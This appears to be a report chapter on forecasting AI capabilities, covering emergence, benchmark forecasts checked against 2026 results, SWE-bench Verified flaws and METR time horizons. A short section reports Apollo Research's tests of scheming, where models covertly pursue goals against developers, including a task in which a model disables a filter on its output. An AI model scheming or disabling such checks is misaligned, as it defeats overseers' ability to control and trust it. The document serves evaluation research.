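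A new training method can change the scale at which a jump appears. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat guessing, although larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models trained with more compute did not. They suggest better data and design differences as possible reasons. Another team found that training models to follow written instructions lowered the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at a much larger scale. Soon afterwards, a different team got a similar benefit in a model with 11 billion parameters and a different design. A curve for p fitted to models trained the old way would not have predicted either change.

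### Apollo's precursor tests

Developers who can't forecast a dangerous ability often test for a simpler one they expect to appear first. Apollo Research checked how well this had worked for its own tests of scheming, which means that a model covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users.

In May 2024, Apollo Research built precursor tests for two skills that scheming requires, reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what someone else knows. In one task, a filter garbled a word that the model had to put in an email, and the model had to notice this and disable the filter. Apollo published tests of scheming itself that December. Apollo's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares results from the two sets of tests for 22 models, with 100 runs per model on each test.

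The precursor tests had low to medium predictive power, depending on the analysis. The easy versions were somewhat useful, and the hard ones were useless or misleading. Apollo Research also looked for pairs of warning thresholds, where no model scoring below the first on the precursors would score above the second on scheming. The pairs that rarely missed a model often held almost trivially. Even with hindsight, the company judged the reliability "clearly insufficient" for high-stakes decisions.

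Its explanation for the hard versions fits the argument about metrics. Many required one unexpected insight, such as suspecting that a filter was changing the model's output, and even very capable models scored zero. A zero on such a test does not show how close the model came, and the precursor can be harder than the ability it is supposed to precede.

Precursor scores correlated strongly with general capability (0.82), but scheming scores correlated much more weakly (0.41, which was not statistically significant). Apollo Research thinks this is partly because its scheming tests also measure whether a model is inclined to scheme, which a test of skill can't be expected to predict. It recommends testing the dangerous ability directly where possible.

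Better precursor tests might still give no warning. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a single change, such as a better way of drawing out a model's abilities, could improve the precursor ability and the dangerous one at the same time.

### Predicting the moment of emergence

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast when an ability would appear, using only models that did not yet have it. They noticed that extra training on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples shift the point further. They modeled a score as

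score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is roughly the score from guessing, and E is the loss below which the ability starts to show. With D training examples, E follows

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

The team fitted this curve to weak models trained on different numbers of examples, then extended it back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. On four benchmarks, it predicted E to within 0.1, and in some cases the prediction held for models trained with up to four times as much compute. An error of 0.1 is not negligible, since the gap in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's code is about 0.08, though losses on different texts aren't strictly comparable. The method requires examples of the task, so it can't cover an ability that nobody has thought of, and for a dangerous task the developer would have to train a model to do it.

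*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* predicts an ability from a component that forms inside the model during training. In 30 small models that differed only in their random starting point, a component that attends to the previous token formed before the ability to continue repeated sequences. The median lead was 975 training steps, about 15 percent of the run, compared with 50 steps for the best rule based on the training loss. Prediction intervals fixed in advance contained 10 of 10 results in one new setting and 9 of 10 in another. But in an artificial language where the component was useful for something else, it also formed in all 10 runs in which the ability could not appear. Combining it with an early sign in the model's behavior removed those false alarms.

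This precursor did much better than Apollo's because the researchers knew how the ability worked and which part had to come first. Nobody knows this about scheming or hacking in a large model. The method also needs a training run already in progress, so it would suit the checkpoint forecasts in *Certified Safe* better than a forecast made before training.

By late 2026, neither side's original position had proved entirely right. Ruan and colleagues had shown in held-out tests that several abilities on the 2022 list were fairly predictable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) write in *Small-Scale Experiments* that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, still lists sudden transitions among the factors that undermine forecasts of what a model will develop.

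For a test with measurable steps, a developer can register the per-step success rate p, the score derived from it, and a range for each. For an ability that smaller models don't show at all, registering the probability that it appears would be better than registering a score of exactly zero.

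## Apollo Research's 2025 forecast of agent benchmarks

In February 2025, Apollo Research also published forecasts of ordinary benchmark scores for specific dates, and enough time has passed to check them. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tried to predict how well the best agent at a given date would score. Each agent runs in a scaffold, the software that lets a model use commands and edit files.

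### Six ways to predict a score

The team used a model's release date and its pretraining compute to forecast its benchmark scores. Two direct methods fit a sigmoid from one of these inputs to the score. The other four go through an intermediate measure of general ability, either the main component of a model's benchmark scores, as in Ruan and colleagues' work, or its rating on Chatbot Arena. On that website, people pick the better of two models' answers, and the site converts their choices into ratings like those of chess players.

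An indirect forecast has two formulas,

z = cx + d and score = σ(ez + f),

where x is the date or the logarithm of compute, z is the intermediate measure and σ is the sigmoid. Substituting the first formula into the second gives a sigmoid in x, so all six methods draw curves of the same shape. They differ in the data behind the curve. The team fitted the line for z only to frontier models, the strongest of their time, but it could fit the sigmoid to every model with a score.

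Chatbot Arena ratings exist for nearly all public frontier models and have no upper limit. But a rating only shows how a model compares with the others in the pool, and people's preferences between answers are indirect evidence of whether a model can fix software.

Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, mostly of reasoning and knowledge. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error on frontier models (root mean squared error, in points out of 100).

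| Method | From release date | From compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Chatbot Arena rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the main component of benchmark scores | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Release date did best as a starting point, although it was the worst single predictor across all the models. Companies often release small, weak models, so release date probably predicts the best model's performance better than a typical model's. Each group held only nine or ten models, few of them on the frontier, and some test periods lasted two months. The backtest therefore gave little evidence about forecasts a year ahead, and none about agents.

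For the real forecast, the team used release date to predict Chatbot Arena rating, and that rating to predict agent benchmark scores. This method had come second, but it needed only public information, while some models lack the benchmark scores needed to calculate the main component.

### The forecasts for January 2026

The study covers three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and a model solves one if its change to the code passes hidden tests. Cybench has 40 hacking challenges from professional-level competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning tasks, scored so that 0 matches the starting code's performance and 1 matches a human expert's.

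The team ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified in a deliberately simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, limiting each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The team used the same scaffold for Cybench, while METR supplied RE-Bench scores for eight models. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the team also made a second forecast that added the best results from public leaderboards.

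The forecast for SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 was 54 percent with the simple scaffold and 87 percent with strong elicitation, though the paper's list of contributions gives 55 and 85 percent. The forecasts for Cybench were 55 and 66 percent, respectively. RE-Bench had a single forecast of 0.73.

The 33-point gap between the two SWE-bench Verified forecasts comes from elicitation alone. Both use the same date, and so the same predicted Chatbot Arena rating, and only the sigmoid differs. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the best model in January 2026 has a rating of 1400 and both sigmoids gain one unit of log-odds per 100 rating points. If agents in the simple scaffold reach 50 percent at a rating of 1384, their forecast score is 54 percent. If agents in the best scaffolds reach 50 percent at 1210, theirs is 87 percent.

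The data already included a gap between scaffolds, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solving about 33 percent of the problems in the simple scaffold and 62.2 percent in the best public one. Top scaffolds often give the model separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again, or make several attempts and choose among them.

### How the forecasts did

SWE-bench has two leaderboards for the Verified problems, which roughly match the study's two conditions. One accepts any system, and the other uses the same minimal agent, mini-SWE-agent, for every model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the top score with the minimal agent, 76.8 percent, according to Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026). It scored 76.4 percent in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an independent set of runs with the same agent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the best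 results with any scaffold at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Best result around then | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple scaffold | 54% | 76.8% | 23 points too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, strong elicitation | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| Cybench, strong elicitation | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |

Only the forecast of 87 percent held up. If errors are normally distributed, the chosen method's backtest error of 9.5 points implies a 90 percent interval of about ±16 points. The simple-scaffold result is well outside that interval, and the Cybench result is at its edge. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, so the comparison isn't exact, but the model would have had to do very badly on the other two to bring its score down to 0.73.

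The results on SWE-bench Verified also show the problem with leaving the elicitation unspecified. Both fell between the two forecasts, so a company could have called 76.8 percent alarming by comparing it with the forecast of 54 percent, or disappointing by comparing it with the forecast of 87 percent. On Cybench, the result exceeded both forecasts, so it was higher than expected whichever scaffold the forecast assumed.

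By early 2026, elicitation mattered much less on SWE-bench Verified. The gap between the minimal agent and the best result was about 4 points, down from 29 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models probably plan, test and retry without a scaffold that prompts them to. But on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* finds that OpenAI's models still score 4 to 25 points higher in the company's own Codex scaffold than with a bare command line. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7 percent with the bare command line, more than the 53.4 percent Anthropic had reported. Because the effect of the scaffold varies so much between models, a forecaster can't just add a standard allowance for better tools.

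Even "a simple scaffold" is too vague for a registered forecast. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits on February 12, 2026, and the scores of the models it retested rose significantly, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. In Vals AI's runs, GPT-5.2 used an average of 2.09 million tokens per problem, so the 2025 study's token cap might have cut off many of its attempts. Developers have also left out problems that don't run reliably on their systems. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 problems.

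The team also forecast when agents would reach 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and expert level on RE-Bench. With strong elicitation, it expected agents to reach 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95 percent interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9 percent in April 2026, about a month later than expected. With the simple scaffold, the team expected 90 percent in January 2028, but ten models had passed 90 percent in Vals AI's runs by September 1, 2026. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored 97 percent. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark because scores are so close to the maximum.

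For Cybench, the strong-elicitation forecast was December 2026, with an interval that began in April. Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, solved every challenge Anthropic gave it, according to *Section 3*, a summary of a later Anthropic report. Anthropic tested it on 35 of the 40 challenges, so its score would have been 87.5 percent if it had failed the other five. It probably reached the forecast level before the interval began, but this is not certain.

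RE-Bench had the widest interval, from August 2025 to May 2033, with a best guess of December 2026. Gemini 3 Pro reached expert level in November 2025, inside the interval but more than a year ahead of the best guess. An interval of nearly eight years is reasonable when only eight models are available, but it is too wide for a developer to base a useful review rule on.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that they fitted their curves almost entirely to models from before the spread of reasoning models, and some of them thought the forecasts were too conservative. Three of the four forecasts in the table were. Human forecasters did better on RE-Bench, perhaps because they could take reasoning models into account. In a survey of 421 people by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 1.1 on RE-Bench (almost exactly right), 62 percent on Cybench (20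 points too low) and 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified (7 points too high).

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) records a similar overestimate. The group had predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. Epoch AI was puzzled that scores had stopped around 80 percent. It doubted that flawed problems were the cause, because it estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of the problems had errors.

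### What was wrong with SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI offered another explanation on February 23, 2026, when it announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. At least six experienced engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4 percent).

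In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions. For example, one problem's tests pass only if the model names a new function "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions. In another 26, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. The remaining 7 had other faults.

The 82 problems are 16.4 percent of the benchmark. If they can't be solved from the problem description alone, the highest fair score would be about 84 percent, and the forecasts of 87 and 88 percent were too high for a fair score. That would also explain why progress seemed to stall at 81 percent.

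OpenAI also found evidence that models had seen some of the problems in training, which would push scores in the opposite direction. The problems and their solutions are public, and companies train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original human fix, or the exact wording of the description, for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included the fact that a parameter required by the hidden tests had appeared in version 4.1 of Django, a web framework.

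For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three software projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) as if deciding whether to accept them. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent. METR adjusted for this strictness by dividing the models' approval rates by 68 percent, so 34 percent approval becomes 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models' adjusted approval rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores. Some rejected changes were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix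 the problem.

METR doesn't conclude that the models lack the ability, because each had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after review. Better prompts might also remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR found some sign that approval rates were rising more slowly than benchmark scores, but that result depended on which models it included.

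The two investigations reached somewhat different results on how often the tests reject good work. METR's maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests and found valid ones for only 1 of 27 problems. OpenAI chose problems that models struggled with, so it would find more faults, and METR's sample is small. Both investigations found that a change can pass the tests without doing the job well.

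OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* later found similar flaws in other coding tests and traced them to how the tests are written. Programmers write tests alongside a code change to check that particular change, often after a long discussion that the model never sees.

### When the test has changed its meaning

The February 2025 forecast of 87 percent was about fixing software. A year later, the same score could mean that a model had become better at fixing software, remembered the published fixes, or guessed what a faulty test required. A review has to distinguish these explanations.

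Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in a *System Card* dated April 7, 2026, scored 93.9 percent on the benchmark. Opus 4.6 had scored 80.8 percent two months earlier. In a LessWrong discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a commenter who had believed the benchmark would top out well below 100 percent called the difference a huge jump. But Apollo's forecast, extended to April, gives about 91 percent, so the model was only 3 points above it, which is not unusual. Earlier models had fallen below the forecast, and Mythos Preview made up the gap all at once. A review rule based on the forecast would not have flagged the largest step in the benchmark's recent history, by a model that Anthropic released only to trusted cyber defenders.

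Memorization doesn't seem to explain most of the step. Anthropic used a Claude-based auditor to estimate the likelihood that each solution came from memory. If the auditor flagged a problem for any model, Anthropic removed that problem from every model's score. According to *SWE-bench*, another summary of Anthropic's report, this removed 8 to 15 percent of the problems at the reference setting and narrowed the lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. That leaves a lead of more than 9 points. However, the auditor can only detect solutions that look memorized, so it could miss cases where a model has memorized the idea of a fix but writes the code in its own way.

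The faulty problems could help show whether a model has seen the answers. Claude Opus 5 scored 97 percent, so it failed 15 problems and must have solved at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had found faulty. Some of those may just be very hard, and a capable model can sometimes guess a likely function name. But a developer could register two forecasts, one for the 418 other problems and a much lower one for the 82. A model that beat only the second forecast would probably have seen the answers, but if it beat the first, the developer would need to look more closely at its abilities.

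Newly written problems are a better check, because no model can have trained on them. A developer could register one forecast for the old benchmark and another for a private set of similar problems, with the same scaffold and limits. If a model beat the first forecast by 15 points and matched the second, it probably did better on the old benchmark because it had trained on those problems. The private set has to be new each time, and people have to check its tests by hand. Three experts checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but OpenAI still needed several rounds of expert review to find the benchmark's faults.

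## METR's time horizons in 2026: a forecast overtaken and a test that ran out

A score on SWE-bench Verified can't rise above 100 percent, so the benchmark stopped being useful once the best models came close. METR's time horizon has no such limit in principle, because it is measured in hours of human work. But it was still limited in 2026 because METR had too few long tasks to give the models.

### From task times to a horizon

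The 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They timed people with the relevant expertise on the tasks and, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, ran each model about eight times on each task. How long a task took people strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. METR thinks this makes sense because agents often have the skills for each step but fail at stringing many steps together.

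METR then fits a logistic curve for each model:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped function used in the earlier forecasts. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50 percent.

If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the odds of success are h/t. A model with a horizon of 2 hours then has odds of 1 to 4 on an 8-hour task, a 20 percent chance, and odds of 4 to 1 on a 30-minute task, an 80 percent chance. Its 80 percent horizon, which METR also publishes, is therefore 30 minutes. The two horizons can differ by much more if β is smaller, so forecasters have to specify which one they are predicting.

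METR estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap. It draws tasks and attempts at random from its results, allowing repeats, until it has a new data set of the same size, then fits the curve again. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95 percent of the estimates form the confidence interval.

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. A straight line on that plot means a constant doubling time, which the 2025 paper estimated at seven months since 2019. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, though he thought the data were also compatible with other readings.

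### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On January 14, 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50 percent horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. She explains these numbers in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which she wrote after joining METR. In January, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she raised this to 24 because the recent pace might have been faster.

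Her range is wide because it is uncertain which trend will continue. Starting from five hours in late November 2025, a doubling time of 210 days gives about 19 hours at the end of 2026. If the 2025 pace of 135 days continued, the result would be about 39 hours, which is her 80th percentile.

In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. A steady climb from 5 hours to Cotra's median of 24 would have put the best model at about 6.6 hours by then. On March 5, she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and that by December she expected over 100 hours on the kind of software task in METR's suite.

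But the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so 6.6 was within it. Cotra's forecast for a date eleven months away was proportionally narrower than METR's measurement of a model that already existed. The middle 60 percent of her forecast ran from 15 to 40 hours. If her errors are normal on a log scale, her 95 percent range was about 8 to 75 hours, so the top was roughly ten times the bottom, compared with more than twelve times for METR's interval.

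The reason is that the suite has few long tasks. By Cotra's count, only 19 of its software tasks took people more than 8 hours. Suppose all 19 take exactly 12 hours, β is 1, and only these tasks affect the estimate. The estimated horizon is then 12 hours times the ratio of tasks solved to tasks failed.

| Tasks solved out of 19 | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| 8 | 9 hours |
| 10 | 13 hours |
| 12 | 21 hours |
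| 14 | 34 hours |
| 16 | 64 hours |
| 18 | 216 hours |
| 19 | no upper limit |

A model with a 63 percent chance on each task will often solve two more or two fewer than average by luck, so its time horizon estimate could easily be anywhere from 13 to 34 hours. With ten times as many tasks, ordinary luck would keep it between about 18 and 24 hours. Overestimates also tend to be larger than underestimates, because each additional success near the top adds more hours than the one before.

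Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally and relied more on the raw results, which showed that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 long tasks at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Those results couldn't pin down the horizon to within a factor of two, but they were good evidence that an agent ten months later would succeed more than half the time at 24-hour tasks.

### A suite with nothing left to measure

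To try to stay ahead of the models, METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, on January 29. It had 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 tasks of eight hours or longer instead of 14. The new estimates mostly fell within the old intervals, but METR already described the new suite as nearly saturated in its progress report for February 2026.

METR estimated the time horizon of the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval lies entirely within the one for Opus 4.6, so a reader could not tell from these estimates alone which model was more capable. On SWE-bench Verified, however, Mythos Preview had beaten Opus 4.6 by 13 points.

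On April 7, before METR had published a score, an outside forecast, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026), predicted a time horizon of about 16 hours. It related the horizons of 19 earlier models to an index of their other benchmark results, which is close to what Ruan and colleagues did with ordinary benchmarks and agent tasks. The prediction matches METR's figure, but this is weak evidence that it was accurate. The test was saturated, so METR's figure was a lower bound, and its interval was consistent with any forecast from 9 to 54 hours.

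The human times are also uncertain. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as if it were known exactly, but for the longest tasks it often has only an estimate. In a note from March 20, METR (2026) explained that this probably inflates the 50 percent horizons of the strongest models. Using one method, METR estimated a reduction of about 30 percent, which would bring Opus 4.6 down to about 8 hours, but it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60 percent.

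Other corrections raise the horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from November 29, counted the people who tried a task and failed. This raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because when some experts fail a task, the times of those who succeeded understate its difficulty. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

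The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis. Multiplying all the horizons by the same factor shifts the line on a log plot up or down without changing its slope. A developer can therefore register a forecast of the rate of progress with more confidence than a forecast of the horizon in hours. ErnestScribbler found one possible exception that he couldn't test. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the error would grow with task length and change the slope.

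### The suite of November 2026

Cotra had doubted in March that her colleagues could write software tasks long enough to measure AI agents through the end of the year, and she wondered whether the unit would still make sense. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but they can divide a month of programming fairly well, and she suspected that many year-long projects are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks. An agent that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, since planning how to divide a six-month project might itself take two months. A colleague suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

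METR published its new suite on November 20. The announcement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

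If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra has reached Cotra's 80th percentile for December. Extending the 3.6-month doubling to the end of the year gives about 50 to 70 hours, depending on whether the extrapolation starts in November or in October, when the model was already in use. Her January forecast was too low, and on these figures her March forecast of over 100 hours was too high. The comparison is rough because the test suite has changed since January. A developer that had registered the same forecast would now have to argue about whether hours measured on the new suite are equivalent to hours measured on the old one.

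Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its own researchers scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved at designing evaluations, with METR rating Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar."

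These grades are hard to use for forecasting because nobody can fit a doubling time to two verbal ratings. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. So a developer can currently register a decent forecast for programming tasks that are checked automatically, but almost no forecast for research judgment, which matters a great deal to whether AI speeds up AI research.

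### An exponential or a sigmoid

On February 9, 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, challenged METR's straight line. The team, from the University of Pennsylvania, used METR's published horizons for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. They fitted a sigmoid,

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. METR had also considered a sigmoid, and found that its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues found it in the past, on June 6, 2025.

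Ge and colleagues' curve fits the old data with a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes, against 18 for METR's exponential. But METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10 percent error counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. An error measured in minutes depends almost entirely on the latest and strongest models. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, and that they tested all their fits on the data used to make them.

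They also proposed a model in which capability is the product of two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for reasoning. They proved that a product of several sigmoids with staggered inflection points first grows exponentially, then slows as the components flatten one by one, and stops growing once all have flattened. Past exponential growth is therefore compatible with a plateau soon. The two-part model, fitted to the data, stays close to METR's curve until about July 3, 2026 and then levels off.

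Later measurements allow a check. The table continues from Opus 4.5's five hours at the two speeds that Greenblatt calculated.

| Date | Best measured horizon | Doubling every 210 days | Doubling every 135 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| February 2026 | 12 hours | 6.4 hours | 7.3 hours |
| April 2026 | 16 hours or more | 7.8 hours | 10 hours |
| November 2026 | about 40 hours (new suite) | 16 hours | 32 hours |

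The single sigmoid did worst. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, which for this curve was June 2025. No model in the data reached five hours, so the curve must have been below five hours then, and its ceiling must be below ten. The two-part model has a higher ceiling. Its reasoning component was due to reach half its maximum in June 2026, when the seven-month trend stood at about ten hours, so the plateau should be somewhere around 20 hours, or about half a working week.

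METR's original exponential forecast was also too low, by a factor of more than two in November. Only the faster trend comes close. The result rules out the plateau that Ge and colleagues thought might be near, at least on tasks with automatic checks. It doesn't refute their warning that the forecasts were fragile, because they had also said that continued exponential growth was plausible and that new breakthroughs could sustain it.

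If a developer had promised in January to review any model whose forecast fell outside METR's interval, the choice of trend would have decided whether Mythos Preview was reviewed. Its interval was 8.5 to 55 hours. The 210-day trend gives 7.8 hours, which would trigger a review, while the 135-day trend gives 10 hours, which would not. Both trends are exponentials fitted to the same series of models, and they differ only in how many years of data the forecaster includes.

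The time-horizon scale itself may be misleading. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A forecaster who extrapolated the pace of progress through the easy stretch would overestimate later progress. Horizons instead grew faster in 2025, even though the best models were already past 30 minutes, so the real acceleration may be larger than METR's plot shows.

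*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that scales for general capability and for other capabilities have the same weakness. On an interval scale such as Celsius, each extra degree means the same increase in temperature. No measure of AI capability works like that, so "exponential" describes the growth in hours but doesn't necessarily describe the growth in ability.

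### Who was too low, and by how much

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with the results (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He included his own, which were more bullish than most.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80 percent horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
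| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

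Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and the progress they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

There are exceptions. Todd's own estimate that the companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most others correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP so far. Greenblatt says he had seen reasonable arguments for an 8-hour horizon by August 2025, but METR first measured one about six months later. The AI Digest and AI Futures Project forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were also too high.

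Todd gives the same reason for several of the misses in the table, so they are not independent evidence of a bias that will continue. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the old rate, so he often guessed a value halfway between what the two rates implied. Cotra did something similar with her 24-hour forecast. A developer in that position would do better to register a figure for each trend (about 19 and 39 hours in Cotra's case) and a probability for each, as with an ability that only some training runs acquire.

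Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that, on a test scored from 0 to 100, going from 2 to 4 percent is about as large a step as going from 10 to 20. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

### Hours on the test and minutes at work

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the time horizons forecasters underestimated overstate how well models do on real work. He compared extrapolations of METR's trend, made from Epoch AI's capabilities index, with data OpenAI and Google have published on how their models do on tasks that employees give them. For matched models, the extrapolated horizon at 80 percent success was 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The horizons in the scenario *AI 2027* were 111 and 114 times as long.

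The extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on September 1, 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's workplace horizon and 177 times Google's, so the workplace horizons are about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either forecast implied.

Some of that gap comes from the extrapolation. In October, Todd thought an 80 percent horizon of 6 hours by the end of the year was on track, which is less than a quarter of 26.7 hours. But 6 hours is still 30 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is close to Naam's matched ratio.

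Impossible tasks could account for much of the rest, an objection Naam discusses. Real requests are sometimes vague, or depend on information the model doesn't have. If 15 percent of tasks are impossible for any model, a model has to succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. With β equal to 1, this makes the 80 percent horizon a quarter as long. If 19 percent are impossible, it is a twentieth as long, and at 20 percent there is no horizon at all, even though the model's ability is the same in every case. A 50 percent horizon would shrink much less, which is a good reason to ask companies for both.

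Naam's comparison also leaves out most of Anthropic's work, because the company has released less detailed data. METR's heavily redacted review of Anthropic found that AI might be doubling the pace of the company's progress, contrary to what the OpenAI and Google figures suggest.

Still, other evidence supports a gap between models' test results and their performance on real work. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index.

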